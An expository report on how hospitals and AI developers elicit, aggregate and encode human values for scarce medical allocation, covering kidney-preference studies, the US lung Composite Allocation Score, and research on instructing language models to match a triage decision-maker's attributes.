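The scores imply that people would choose the first profile over the second about 81 per cent of the time. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not mean that saving the first patient is more than four times as important. They had also never asked people whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. They therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set with the highest total score among those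 that reach this number.

In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients with each profile. The new algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, hardly changed the results. A hospital that only breaks ties therefore probably needs only a ranking. A hospital that wants to weigh a patient's claim against the number of patients treated needs to know how large the differences between claims are, and should ask people about that directly.

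Almost all of the effect fell on pairs that were already hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. The profiles didn't mention blood type, so respondents could not have known that their views on drinking would affect this group most. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues, consulted people with a stake in a service that transported donated food. According to Keswani and colleagues, these stakeholders compared pairs of allocations that differed in fairness and efficiency, and the project used their choices to train a model of their preferences. This is closer to what a hospital needs than a survey of strangers, because the people answering would be affected by the result. But Keswani and colleagues include WeBuildAI among several projects that modelled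 people as adding up weighted features without testing whether they decide that way.

### People who change their answers

Most surveys ask each question once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked the same people about the same kidney patients repeatedly over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, 82 people joined and 52 gave enough answers to analyse. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions. Six dilemmas appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time.

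The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice, so the minimum is 50 per cent. Average stability was 99 per cent or more in three easy dilemmas and between 86 and 88 per cent in three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six dilemmas. If someone is 86 per cent stable on a dilemma, two randomly chosen answers of theirs will differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

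Carelessness is unlikely to explain why people changed their answers. In the hard dilemmas, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in one case. Answers also changed more often when the person's own weights gave the two patients similar values. This fits a logit model, which predicts nearly a coin toss when values are close. But researchers also learn the most about where a person draws the line from these close cases.

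Asking people the same question repeatedly can show whether a vote is divided because they disagree with one another or because they are undecided. In one hard dilemma, 52.9 per cent of answers favoured a patient who would gain 10 years and had an elderly dependent over one who would gain 20 years and had none. If everyone had been undecided and chosen at random each time, the average stability of people's answers would have been around 60 per cent. It was 86 per cent, so most of the split came from disagreement between people whose own answers were fairly consistent.

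Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. For a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the figure was 88.6 per cent. The researchers take the gap between 79.6 and 88.6 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. It may be, but a person with fixed weights would also fall below 88.6 per cent if they wavered over close calls, because the simulated respondent never made random errors.

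They advise matching the effort to the stakes. A single survey may be enough where 80 to 90 per cent stability is acceptable or the answers are likely to be clear. For decisions such as who gets a kidney, researchers should ask again on another day. Both samples were small and American, and the participants had nothing at stake, so the answers of doctors or kidney patients might be more or less stable.

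### People who would rather flip a coin

Forcing respondents to choose conceals that some don't want to. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin and did so in 30 per cent of its answers.

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
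|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – |
| Allowed to flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Analysts often discard requests for a coin flip or count each as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduces the result when people are forced to choose. The more popular patient won 83 per cent of the forced votes, but dropping the coin flips gives 89 per cent and splitting them gives 77 per cent. Matching the 83 per cent would require giving that patient about seven in ten of the coin flips. Many people who asked for a coin flip therefore probably did prefer one patient, but thought the preference too slight to decide who got the kidney.

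McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two kidney patients who are identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When people have to choose between them, they overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin when that is an option. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the forced choices would estimate a large difference in value between the patients, and a system that used it would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time.

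One way to allow for indecision is to add a third option to the logit. If d is the difference in value between the patients and λ is the appeal of not choosing, then:

chance of flipping a coin = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d)

With λ = 1, the chance of a coin flip is 58 per cent when the patients have equal value and 27 per cent when they differ by 2. This version assumes that people flip coins because the two claims are close. People may also flip because both patients have strong claims, or because each is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues fitted models of these and other motives to a second set of answers. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, closeness was the best explanation for 29 and two strong claims for 22. The ordinary logit was best for 5, and a neural network, which doesn't identify a motive, was best for 30. These labels are rough because each person's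 model was fitted to only 20 answers, but they make it unlikely that everyone flips for the same reason.

The option of a coin flip matters for software as well as for surveys. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that language models rarely chose a coin flip even when they could, so a hospital that wants a lottery for close cases has to specify one.

### Rules that no weighted sum can follow

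In the 20 interviews mentioned above, participants often described methods other than adding up weighted features. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before comparing patients. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether the patient had one or two. Others had heard that people on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, so they counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. One participant compared years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Many said that weighting features best described what they did, but they could not give precise weights.

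Some of these rules are easy to accommodate. If a respondent cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the designer can record that feature as yes or no and keep the weighted sum. Thresholds on the difference between two patients are harder to accommodate. For example, a respondent might give the kidney to whoever would gain more years of life if the gap is at least five years, and otherwise to whoever has more dependents.

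| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 17 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | 2 |

This person chooses Y over X and Z over Y because the difference in years gained is three each time. But X would gain six years more than Z, so the person chooses X over Z. These choices form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce all three. A weighted sum would treat at least one of them as an error.

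A respondent's choices between pairs of patients can form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A hospital with one kidney and all three patients waiting can't follow these preferences, because whichever patient it picks, the respondent prefers another. Software that reasoned exactly like the respondent would have the same problem. The best response is to show the respondent the circle and ask which choice they would give up.

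Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested a rule-based alternative. Their models first process the features with rules learned from a person's choices, then combine the results with a fixed formula such as Bradley-Terry. On a kidney allocation task, these models were at least as accurate as earlier ones, so a designer can use a more realistic model without losing accuracy. But accuracy doesn't prove that people use the learned rules, so the designer should show each person their rules in words and ask whether they recognise them.

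### Letting people reconsider

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. Two did so when the interviewer asked why dependents mattered. Six were uncertain about some of their judgments, and one said after choosing a patient, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

A single survey would have recorded the participants' first answers as their values. The argument for deliberation is that an answer people still hold after being asked for their reasons is a better guide to what they value. Deliberation also lets people correct factual mistakes. For instance, some participants counted obesity against a patient if they thought the patient was responsible for it, while others pointed to genetic causes and poverty.

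The change could also come from the conversation, because asking about one feature can make it seem more important, and so can a confident speaker in a group. None of the kidney studies described here asked people again weeks after a discussion to see whether their new answers lasted. A hospital could do this cheaply by collecting private answers before the discussion, just after it and a month later. It could then trust the revised answers more if they hadn't changed during that month.

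Users seem to want to be able to adjust an AI's reasoning. In a survey of 150 Americans by Keswani and colleagues, more than half called this essential or very desirable in self-driving cars and kidney allocation.

### Whom to ask

The choice of respondents can change the policy. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites a study by Krütli and colleagues in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public differed significantly over how to allocate organs. In the Jordanian survey, lay people supported treating the sickest first much more than physicians did.

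Each group knows something the others don't. Patients know what waiting is like, but each has an interest in the result, and those already on a list cannot speak for people who never reached one. Clinicians can predict how a rule will affect patients, but Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much a patient's children should count. In one study cited in the interview paper, kidney specialists preferred to leave the social questions to policymakers. Taxpayers pay for extra beds and needless visits, and any of them may become a patient. Ethicists can find contradictions and explain what a principle implies, but this gives them no special authority to choose between principles.

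A hospital should give each group a different role rather than put the same questionnaire to everyone and pool the answers. Clinicians could explain the consequences, and patients and the public could then say which features may count and how to trade them off. Ethicists could check the result for contradictions. If the groups still disagree, the hospital should report their answers separately. How to combine those answers, by voting or averaging, is a separate decision.

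### When a popular preference should not become the rule

Public preferences matter because the public pays for the service and donates the organs, and because a rule that most people find repugnant may reduce donations. But even an accurate survey of those preferences doesn't establish that a hospital should act on them.

Respondents in both the UK and US surveys gave lower priority to heavy drinkers. Some of the people interviewed about kidneys worried that a heavy drinker might not take care of the new organ. Clinicians can check this against patients' outcomes, and if it is true, a forecast of survival already includes it. Others thought people should answer for the harm they did to themselves by drinking. Outcome data can't confirm that view, and a hospital that adopts it has to defend punishing patients by giving them lower priority. Pairwise choices give drinking the same weight whichever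 reason people have, so the hospital has to ask for their reasons.

A hospital should also reject a preference if it rests on a factual mistake, if it violates a patient's rights, or if its burden falls on a small group in a way the respondents never considered. The blood type result in the kidney simulations shows how the last problem could arise. The hospital should publish what people said, what it changed and why. It should not quietly adjust the weights until it likes the result, because it would then be using its own values while claiming public support.

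### A checklist for judging an elicitation

1. Compare the questions with the decision. Choices between two individuals can support a tie-break, but they don't show how many patients of one kind equal one of another.
2. Find out who chose the features, and whether respondents could reject any before they had to use them.
3. Look for questions in which the important features conflict. Without them, the weights show what people agree on but not how much it matters to them.
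4. Check whether people answered the hard questions more than once, on different days. An average that includes easy questions will make them look more stable than they are.
5. See whether respondents could decline or ask for a lottery, and how the analysts counted those answers.
6. Ask whether the analysts compared a weighted sum with at least one rule-based model, looked for circular choices, and showed respondents the resulting rule.
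7. Read who took part, who dropped out and who was missing. In the stability study above, 30 of 82 people gave too few answers to analyse.
8. Find out what respondents knew about the consequences, and whether they could revise their answers after seeing what their weights would do to real waiting lists.
9. Identify who had the authority to reject a preference, and read the reasons they gave.

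## Combining conflicting values into an allocation rule

A hospital that asks patients, clinicians and taxpayers about their values will usually get conflicting answers. To turn these into an allocation rule, it has to aggregate different people's views and trade off criteria such as urgency and expected benefit. The trade-off would be necessary even if everyone agreed. Designers often do both at once by averaging the weights people give each criterion and using the averages to score patients. This can give a bed to a patient whom most of those people would have ranked last.

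### Averaging weights and counting votes

Suppose three patients need the same bed. The hospital scores each from 0 to 1 on urgency and on expected benefit. Patient A scores 1 and 0, patient B scores 0 and 1, and patient C scores 0.55 on both. Two stakeholders weight urgency at 0.6 and benefit at 0.4. A third gives urgency no weight.

| Weight on urgency | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
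| First stakeholder, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | A, C, B |
| Second stakeholder, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | A, C, B |
| Third stakeholder, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | B, C, A |
| Average, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | B, C, A |

Averaging the weights selects B, whom two of the three stakeholders rank last. A Borda count, which gives a patient two points for each first place and one for each second place, selects A with 4 points, ahead of C with 3 and B with 2. A hospital that wants no stakeholder to find the result terrible would choose C, because nobody scores C below 0.55.

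A developer could therefore claim that a system "reflects the stakeholders' values" whichever of these patients it picks. The claim means little until the developer also states how the values were combined and how many stakeholders would reject the result.

Averaging gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the third stakeholder's true weight for urgency is 0.2. If they report it honestly, the average is about 0.47 and C wins narrowly. If they claim a weight of 0, the bed goes to B, the patient they prefer. The result of a Borda count depends on who else is waiting. Suppose two more patients arrive, one scoring 0.5 on both criteria and the other 0.45. Every stakeholder ranks both of them below C, yet their arrival moves the bed from A to C, who now leads by 9 points to 8. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings of three or more options into a group ranking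 has some problem of this kind, unless it lets one person decide.

Averaged weights are practical for a rule that runs every day because two patients keep the same order no matter who else joins the list. The hospital can reduce the risk of an unpopular average by drafting several complete rules, showing stakeholders which patients each rule would treat, and letting them vote on the rules. In the example, two of the three stakeholders would have noticed that the average ranks their last choice first.

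### Four kinds of rule

Now suppose the hospital has agreed on what matters, and four patients need its two intensive care beds. These figures are invented.

| Patient | Risk of death without a bed | Gain in chance of survival from a bed | Lives in a poor district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | 10 points | No |
| Omar | 70% | 30 points | No |
| Lena | 50% | 40 points | Yes |
| Paul | 60% | 20 points | Yes |

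The hospital could use any of four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Who gets the beds | Extra survivors per 100 such nights |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tiers: anyone with a risk above 90% first, then by gain | Ruth and Lena | 50 |
| Weighted score: one quarter risk, three quarters gain | Lena and Omar | 70 |
| Reserve: one open bed by score, then one for the poor district | Lena and Paul | 60 |
| Weighted lottery: one ticket per 10 points of gain | Ruth 23%, Omar 61%, Lena 72%, Paul 44% | 58 on average |

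Strict tiers are easy to apply in the middle of the night and easy to check afterwards. They suit priorities that nothing else should outweigh. Their weakness is that a small difference near a boundary can decide who gets treated. Ruth gets a bed that would help Omar three times as much, but she would lose it if her risk were 89 per cent. The previous US system for allocating lungs grouped candidates by distance, among other things, with one boundary at 250 nautical miles. Valapour and colleagues illustrate the problem with candidates at 248 and 252 miles, who are almost equally far away but fall into different groups.

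Tiers also discard information about the people inside them. The US still allocates hearts using six levels of urgency. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that Lyden and colleagues compared these levels with a continuous risk score on the same waiting lists. The area under the curve was 0.807 for the score and 0.693 for the levels. The candidate ranked first by the score had a 15.7 per cent risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2 per cent for the candidate ranked first by the levels. Some of this improvement probably comes from the score's five laboratory measurements and would remain if doctors used the score to sort candidates into tiers.

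A weighted score has no boundaries and can include every criterion at once. It saves the most lives in this example because most of its weight is on gain. But it lets any criterion compensate for any other, so enough minor advantages can outweigh a grave need. Absolute prohibitions, such as the one on unloading a patient from an ambulance, must still stay outside the score.

Reserves set aside part of the supply for a group and leave the rest open to everyone. The economists Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez proposed them for pandemic rationing in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2020). They point out that reserves let a hospital honour several principles without combining them into a single score, because each part of the supply can have its own order of priority.

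The order in which the hospital fills the beds affects who gets one. In the table, the hospital fills the open bed first, and Lena gets it because she has the highest score. Paul then gets the reserved bed. If the hospital fills the reserved bed first, Lena gets that one and Omar gets the open bed, which is the same result as with no reserve. Both versions reserve half the beds for the poor district, so a policy that states only the percentage leaves the order to whoever writes the software.

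In March 2021 California reserved 40 per cent of COVID-19 vaccine doses for communities in the most disadvantaged quarter of its Healthy Places Index, a measure of local living conditions. *California's COVID-19 Vaccine Equity Policy* (Hoover et al., 2024) estimated that vaccination rates in these communities rose by about 28 per cent after the change and that the change prevented nearly 700 deaths there. The communities still had more than their share of cases and deaths. The estimates depend on a comparison with places that did not get priority and also differed in other ways, but most allocation rules have weaker evidence behind them.

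A weighted lottery gives every patient some chance of a bed, which matters when the differences between patients are small or disputed. It also makes favouritism harder, provided outsiders can verify the draw. However, Lena and Omar, the two patients who are expected to gain most, both get beds in only 37 per cent of draws. A hospital confident in its predictions would find that hard to justify to Lena's family. The drawback is smaller if the hospital doubts its predictions, because the patients who seem to gain most may not be the ones who do.

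### The US lung score

The largest working example of a weighted score ranks people waiting for lungs in the United States. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs US organ allocation, introduced this lung Composite Allocation Score in March 2023. It calls the approach continuous distribution because one score replaces the old groups and boundaries. *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, which OPTN updated in May 2026, gives the current weights.

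| Component | Maximum points | Who earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.6111 | People expected to die soon without a transplant |
| Survival after transplant | 23.6111 | People expected to live the full five years counted |
| Childhood | 18.8889 | Anyone under 18 when listed |
| Placement efficiency | 15.0000 | People at hospitals close to the donor |
| Blood type | 4.7222 | People with type O |
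| Antibodies | 4.7222 | People whose immune system would reject most donors' lungs |
| Height | 4.7222 | People whose chests fit few donors' lungs |
| Prior living donor | 4.7222 | Anyone who has donated an organ |

OPTN converts each fact about a candidate into a rating between 0 and 100 per cent, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. For urgency and survival, the formulas are:

urgency points = 23.6111 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

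survival points = 23.6111 × y / 1826

The variable d is the number of days the candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and y is the number they can expect to live in the five years after one. The survival scale is linear, so 100 more expected days always add 1.3 points. The urgency scale is steeply curved, so a candidate whose expectation falls from 300 days to 200 gains 2.5 points, while one whose expectation falls from 100 days to zero gains 14.4. OPTN chose the curve to magnify differences between the candidates least able to wait.

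Suppose lungs become available and two adults match. Both have type O blood, no relevant antibodies, and a height that rules out half of donors. One is at a hospital 40 nautical miles away. This patient can expect 300 days of life in the next year without a transplant and 1,500 days in the five years after one. The other is 800 miles away and sicker, and can expect 120 days without a transplant and 1,400 after one, over the same periods. The table gives their scores under the current rule and under the one that OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) set out to replace. The totals use unrounded figures.

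| | Nearer patient, old rule | Sicker patient, old rule | Nearer patient, current rule | Sicker patient, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.81 | 8.00 | 0.76 | 7.55 |
| Survival after transplant | 20.54 | 19.17 | 19.40 | 18.10 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Height | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Placement efficiency | 9.99 | 7.69 | 14.76 | 6.75 |
| Total | 36.79 | 40.31 | 40.07 | 37.56 |

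The sicker patient came first until May 2026 and now comes second. OPTN raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent, and most of the public argument has been about that increase, which alone would have left the sicker patient 2 points ahead. OPTN also changed the curve that converts distance into points, which now falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. For these two patients, the curve matters more than the weight. The sicker patient would still come first within about 630 miles.

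### How OPTN chose the weights

OPTN began with a public exercise in the summer of 2020, using the analytic hierarchy process. In this method, respondents compare criteria two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival after transplant and 4 times as important as efficiency, and that survival is 3 times as important as efficiency. The analyst takes the geometric mean of each criterion's comparisons, counting its comparison with itself as 1:

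urgency: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00

survival: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14

efficiency: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 56, 32 and 12 per cent. The answers are slightly inconsistent, since twice 3 is 6 but the respondent said 4. Analysts measure such inconsistency and can ask people to reconsider their answers if it is large.

The method is simple enough for patients to use, but its questions are vague. Whether urgency is 4 times as important as efficiency depends on how much of each is at stake. The difference between dying this week and surviving the year matters far more than 50 miles of travel, but a difference of a few days may matter less than 3,000 miles. People who answer without knowing the ranges may have quite different comparisons in mind. Any group weight calculated from their answers also has the problem of the three stakeholders, because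 most of them may not accept the resulting ranking.

Besides the exercise, OPTN used a revealed-preference analysis from January 2021, which it cites in a policy notice. In that analysis, Stewart, Wood and colleagues looked for composite scores that would approximate the existing policy. The results showed the committee roughly what values were implicit in the old rules, so that it could decide where to depart from them. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of such analysis led to weights of 15 per cent for candidate biology (blood type, antibodies and height together) and 20 per cent for patient access. The final rule raised patient access to 25 per cent, with 20 for children and 5 for prior living donors.

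The lung committee wanted to see the consequences of different choices for the remaining weights. Valapour and colleagues simulated six sets of weights and found that deaths on the waiting list fell by 36 to 47 per cent compared with the old system, with larger falls when placement efficiency counted for less. The New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, says that this is why the committee settled on 10 per cent for efficiency. It also says that nearly 200 clinicians, patients and administrators took part over two years, and that researchers at MIT helped with the modelling.

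Simulation partly made up for the vagueness of the comparisons by letting the committee choose between expected results as well as abstract weights. It could not determine how many deaths a shorter flight was worth. Its results also depended on the simulated patients behaving like real ones, and in one respect they did not.

### The blood type error and the results since 2023

Candidates with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. Candidates with other blood types can also receive type O lungs, so type O candidates compete with everyone for the only lungs they can accept. In July 2023, four months after the score came into use, OPTN found that the simulations behind it had not screened out incompatible blood types, an error described in OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. The simulations had in effect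 let type O candidates receive lungs that would have harmed them, which made their prospects look better than they were.

OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports that transplants for type O recipients fell from 646 in the period before the policy to 601 in its first six months. On the curve the score uses for height and antibodies, a candidate incompatible with half of donors gets only 9 per cent of the available points, or 0.45 out of 5. In a correction that took effect on 27 September 2023, OPTN rescaled the blood type curve so that type O candidates get all 5 points. The difference is about what a candidate gets for having donated an organ.

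The overall results have been good. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reported that, after a year, transplants had risen from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Removals from the list because patients had died or become too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in survival six months after a transplant, so the sicker recipients do not seem to have done worse. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the supply of lungs may also have changed.

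Women's transplant rate relative to men's also rose under the score, from 0.68 to 0.84 after adjustment for other differences, according to HealthDay's *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men*. The points for height probably help, since women are shorter on average and fewer donors' lungs fit them.

The blood type correction worked only in part. In an October 2025 committee summary, OPTN (2025) compared the two years after the correction with the two years before continuous distribution. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly for candidates with type O and type B blood. Transplant rates rose for every blood type but rose least for type O, so these candidates are better off than before but further behind everyone else. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the aim was to help type O candidates or to make their chances equal, which cannot be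 inferred from the weight of 5 points.

A different problem led to the 2026 change. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in lungs allocated out of ranking order. The rise coincided with the new score, under which the top of a list can include candidates at many distant hospitals. OPTN's lung committee hurriedly modelled several remedies. According to the board minutes of OPTN (2025), raising the weight on efficiency above 15 per cent was associated with more deaths on the waiting list, and short candidates were sensitive to the change even at 15 per cent. The committee was unanimously uncomfortable with making any change, partly because out-of-order allocation was already falling, but recommended the 15 per cent option if the board insisted. The board adopted it by 30 votes to 2.

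The change took effect in May 2026 as an emergency measure and lapses after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation has objected to the lack of evidence and warned of harm to type O candidates and people with many antibodies. A study of 3,917 adult candidates' records, described by Respiratory Therapy, also found that the change moves type O candidates down more than others. This happens because cutting all the other weights by the same proportion took 0.28 points from each type O candidate and 0.02 from each type A candidate.

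Development of continuous distribution for other organs was on hold in November 2025, when OPTN's board discussed what the lung decision would mean for restarting it. In January 2026, the agenda for OPTN's executive committee included a vote to move "Optimizing Liver Allocation" into development (OPTN, 2026). The project's title doesn't specify a composite score. Neither record gives a date for switching kidneys or livers to continuous distribution. In late 2026, lungs therefore remain the only full test of the approach, and the trouble with out-of-order allocation is one reason for caution about extending it to other organs.

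### For and against explicit weights

The history of the lung score is good evidence that weights should be written down. OPTN traced the blood type problem to a specific error and corrected it by changing the points for each blood type, less than seven months after the score began. When the board changed the weights in 2026, a consortium of New York hospitals could say which weights had changed, by how much, and which patients would lose out. If a committee had been deciding case by case, its critics would first have had to prove that it had a consistent policy.

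Explicit weights also make decisions more consistent. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues give the example of a guideline that puts urgency first, which doctors may misapply by giving more weight to expected survival. Software that weights urgency at 70 per cent and survival at 30 per cent is less likely to make that mistake. They acknowledge that such software may be too rigid for nuanced decisions, such as when to end life support. The lung score partly addresses this by letting hospitals ask a review board for extra points in unusual cases. This works as long as exceptions stay rare, because otherwise the board would be deciding many cases individually again.

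Critics can fairly complain of false precision. OPTN's weight for urgency is 23.6111 because OPTN cut it from 25 by one eighteenth to make room for 5 more points of efficiency. No evidence shows that 23.6111 is a better weight than 23 or 24. The predictions used in the score are even less precise, and HRSA warns on the calculator's page that the tool cannot accurately predict how long any patient will live. In the example, the nearer patient leads by 2.5 points, and an error of about 190 days in either patient's predicted survival after transplant would be enough to reverse the order.

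An allocator can test how often the ranking changes under other reasonable weights and plausible errors, and hold a lottery between candidates whose order is unstable. Someone still has to set a cutoff for how close candidates must be to enter a lottery. But candidates just on either side of that cutoff have similar claims, and those who lose a lottery at least had a chance of being chosen.

Spizzirri raises a deeper objection, that some values have no common measure. The score gives past kidney donors 4.72 points, which can be justified by gratitude or fairness. A candidate expected to live only 166 days of the next year gets the same 4.72 points more than one expected to live all 365. Many people would say that gratitude and danger of death cannot be exchanged at any rate. They may be right, but as with the thief's conduct, someone still has to choose, and if a committee refuses to set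 a rate, its decisions will imply one, or several inconsistent ones. The objection does support keeping some considerations out of the sum, as a reserve or a fixed constraint does, and being modest about the number chosen.

The effects of scaling are harder to see. The published table for the lung score gives urgency and survival after transplant equal weights, but the two rarely count equally. A candidate who can expect 200 days without a transplant earns 3.2 points for urgency, while a typical 1,270 days afterwards earns 16.4 for survival. Even these totals do not show how much each component affects the ranking, because points that every candidate gets do not change it. A component's effect depends on how far candidates differ on it, which in turn depends on the scoring curve and on who is waiting.

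OPTN publishes its formulas, which lets specialists work out the exchange rates between values but doesn't do much for patients. One former lung recipient wrote to OPTN during the public comments as though the board had abolished the score. A list of the exchange rates would be more useful. For example, being under 18 when listed counts as much as 1,461 days of expected survival after a transplant, or four of the five years the score can count. A parent, a surgeon and a 60-year-old on the waiting list can all judge whether that is right, which a weight of 18.8889 would not let them do.

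## Making a system follow a stated set of values, and measuring whether it does

The US lung score follows its weights exactly because a computer calculates it by arithmetic from data that hospitals enter. Battlefield triage rarely starts with such structured data. A medic may have two sentences about each casualty, and software has to work out from them which values are relevant before it can apply any. Language models can read these descriptions, but instructing a model to follow a set of values doesn't guarantee that it will.

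DARPA's In the Moment programme has funded much of the research on this problem. Trusted experts disagree about difficult decisions and nobody can show which of them is right, so its software is designed to match one particular person. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains that aiming for a consensus works when experts have similar backgrounds and mostly agree. When they don't, the builders need a description of how the person the software is meant to match makes decisions.

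### From a medic's answers to a profile

The programme describes people by their attributes. The table lists the six attributes in Hu and colleagues' dataset and four from a later evaluation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

| Attribute | What someone with a high score tends to do | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rule even when an exception looks sensible | Hu and colleagues |
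| Fairness | Ignore patients' group, identity and past actions | Hu and colleagues |
| Risk aversion | Accept a slightly worse expected result to avoid a very bad one | Hu and colleagues |
| Continuing care | Stay with current patients | Hu and colleagues |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well | Hu and colleagues |
| Utilitarianism | Save the most people, even by withholding care from those it is unlikely to help | Hu and colleagues |
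| Merit focus | Rank patients by their responsibility for what happened | McVay and colleagues |
| Affiliation focus | Favour patients closer to their own military unit | McVay and colleagues |
| Personal safety | Protect themselves first when there is danger | McVay and colleagues |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating the ones at hand | McVay and colleagues |

Some of these attributes overlap and others conflict. Merit focus is close to moral desert, and a medic who always leaves to search for more casualties can't also score high on continuing care. Fairness as defined here ignores a patient's past actions, so a target that sets both fairness and moral desert to their maximum is contradictory.

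To measure an attribute, researchers ask people to choose between options that express it to different degrees. In an example from *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, an army medic treating casualties after an attack on a remote base must choose between a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. On a 0 to 100 scale for ingroup bias, which is much the same as affiliation focus, treating the soldier scores 100 and treating the enemy scores 10. A medic who answered ten such questions and chose the soldier six times would average (6 × 100 + 4 × 10) / 10 = 64.

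Cohn and colleagues also gave participants questionnaires on traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules, and looked for links between their answers and their triage choices. They assume that an attribute stays the same even when behaviour changes. For example, a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible might first treat patients who are likely to survive, then turn to the most critical ones once enough of the others are safe. Cohn and colleagues treat both choices as expressions of the same attribute.

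This is a sensible reading of that medic, but it makes a profile hard to refute, because almost any change in behaviour could count as adapting to circumstances. Researchers can guard against this by using the profile to predict what the person will do in new scenarios, and recording the predictions before the person responds.

### Telling a language model what to value

The simplest way to steer a language model is to describe the desired behavior in its instructions. Hu and colleagues wrote two instructions for each attribute, one for a high level and one for a low level. Each instruction defines the attribute and describes how people with that level of it behave. The model then reads a scenario, writes a reason and picks an option, with no further training.

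Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Hu and colleagues ask each question ten times, five with the high instruction and five with the low one. If the target is high, each answer under the high instruction adds a vote for the option it chooses, and each answer under the low instruction takes a vote away from the option it chooses. For example, if the target is a medic with a strong affiliation focus and the model leans towards treating the enemy because of his wound, each answer under the low instruction that chooses the enemy counts against treating him.

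| | Votes for the soldier | Votes for the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| High instruction | 2 | 3 |
| Low instruction | 0 | 5 |
| High minus low | +2 | −2 |

A simple majority under the high instruction would select the enemy. The weighted vote selects the soldier because it measures how far the instruction moved the model and cancels out the model's existing leaning. The drawback is that a very small movement can decide the case. The soldier would still have won with only one vote out of ten, if that vote had come under the high instruction.

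The next table shows how often four models from 2023 chose the option that matched the target, with high targets before the slash and low targets after it.

| Model | No target | Instruction | Instruction and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 61% / 39% | 58% / 39% | 47% / 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% / 46% | 73% / 64% | 81% / 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% / 45% | 69% / 55% | 75% / 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% / 51% | 80% / 76% | 83% / 86% |

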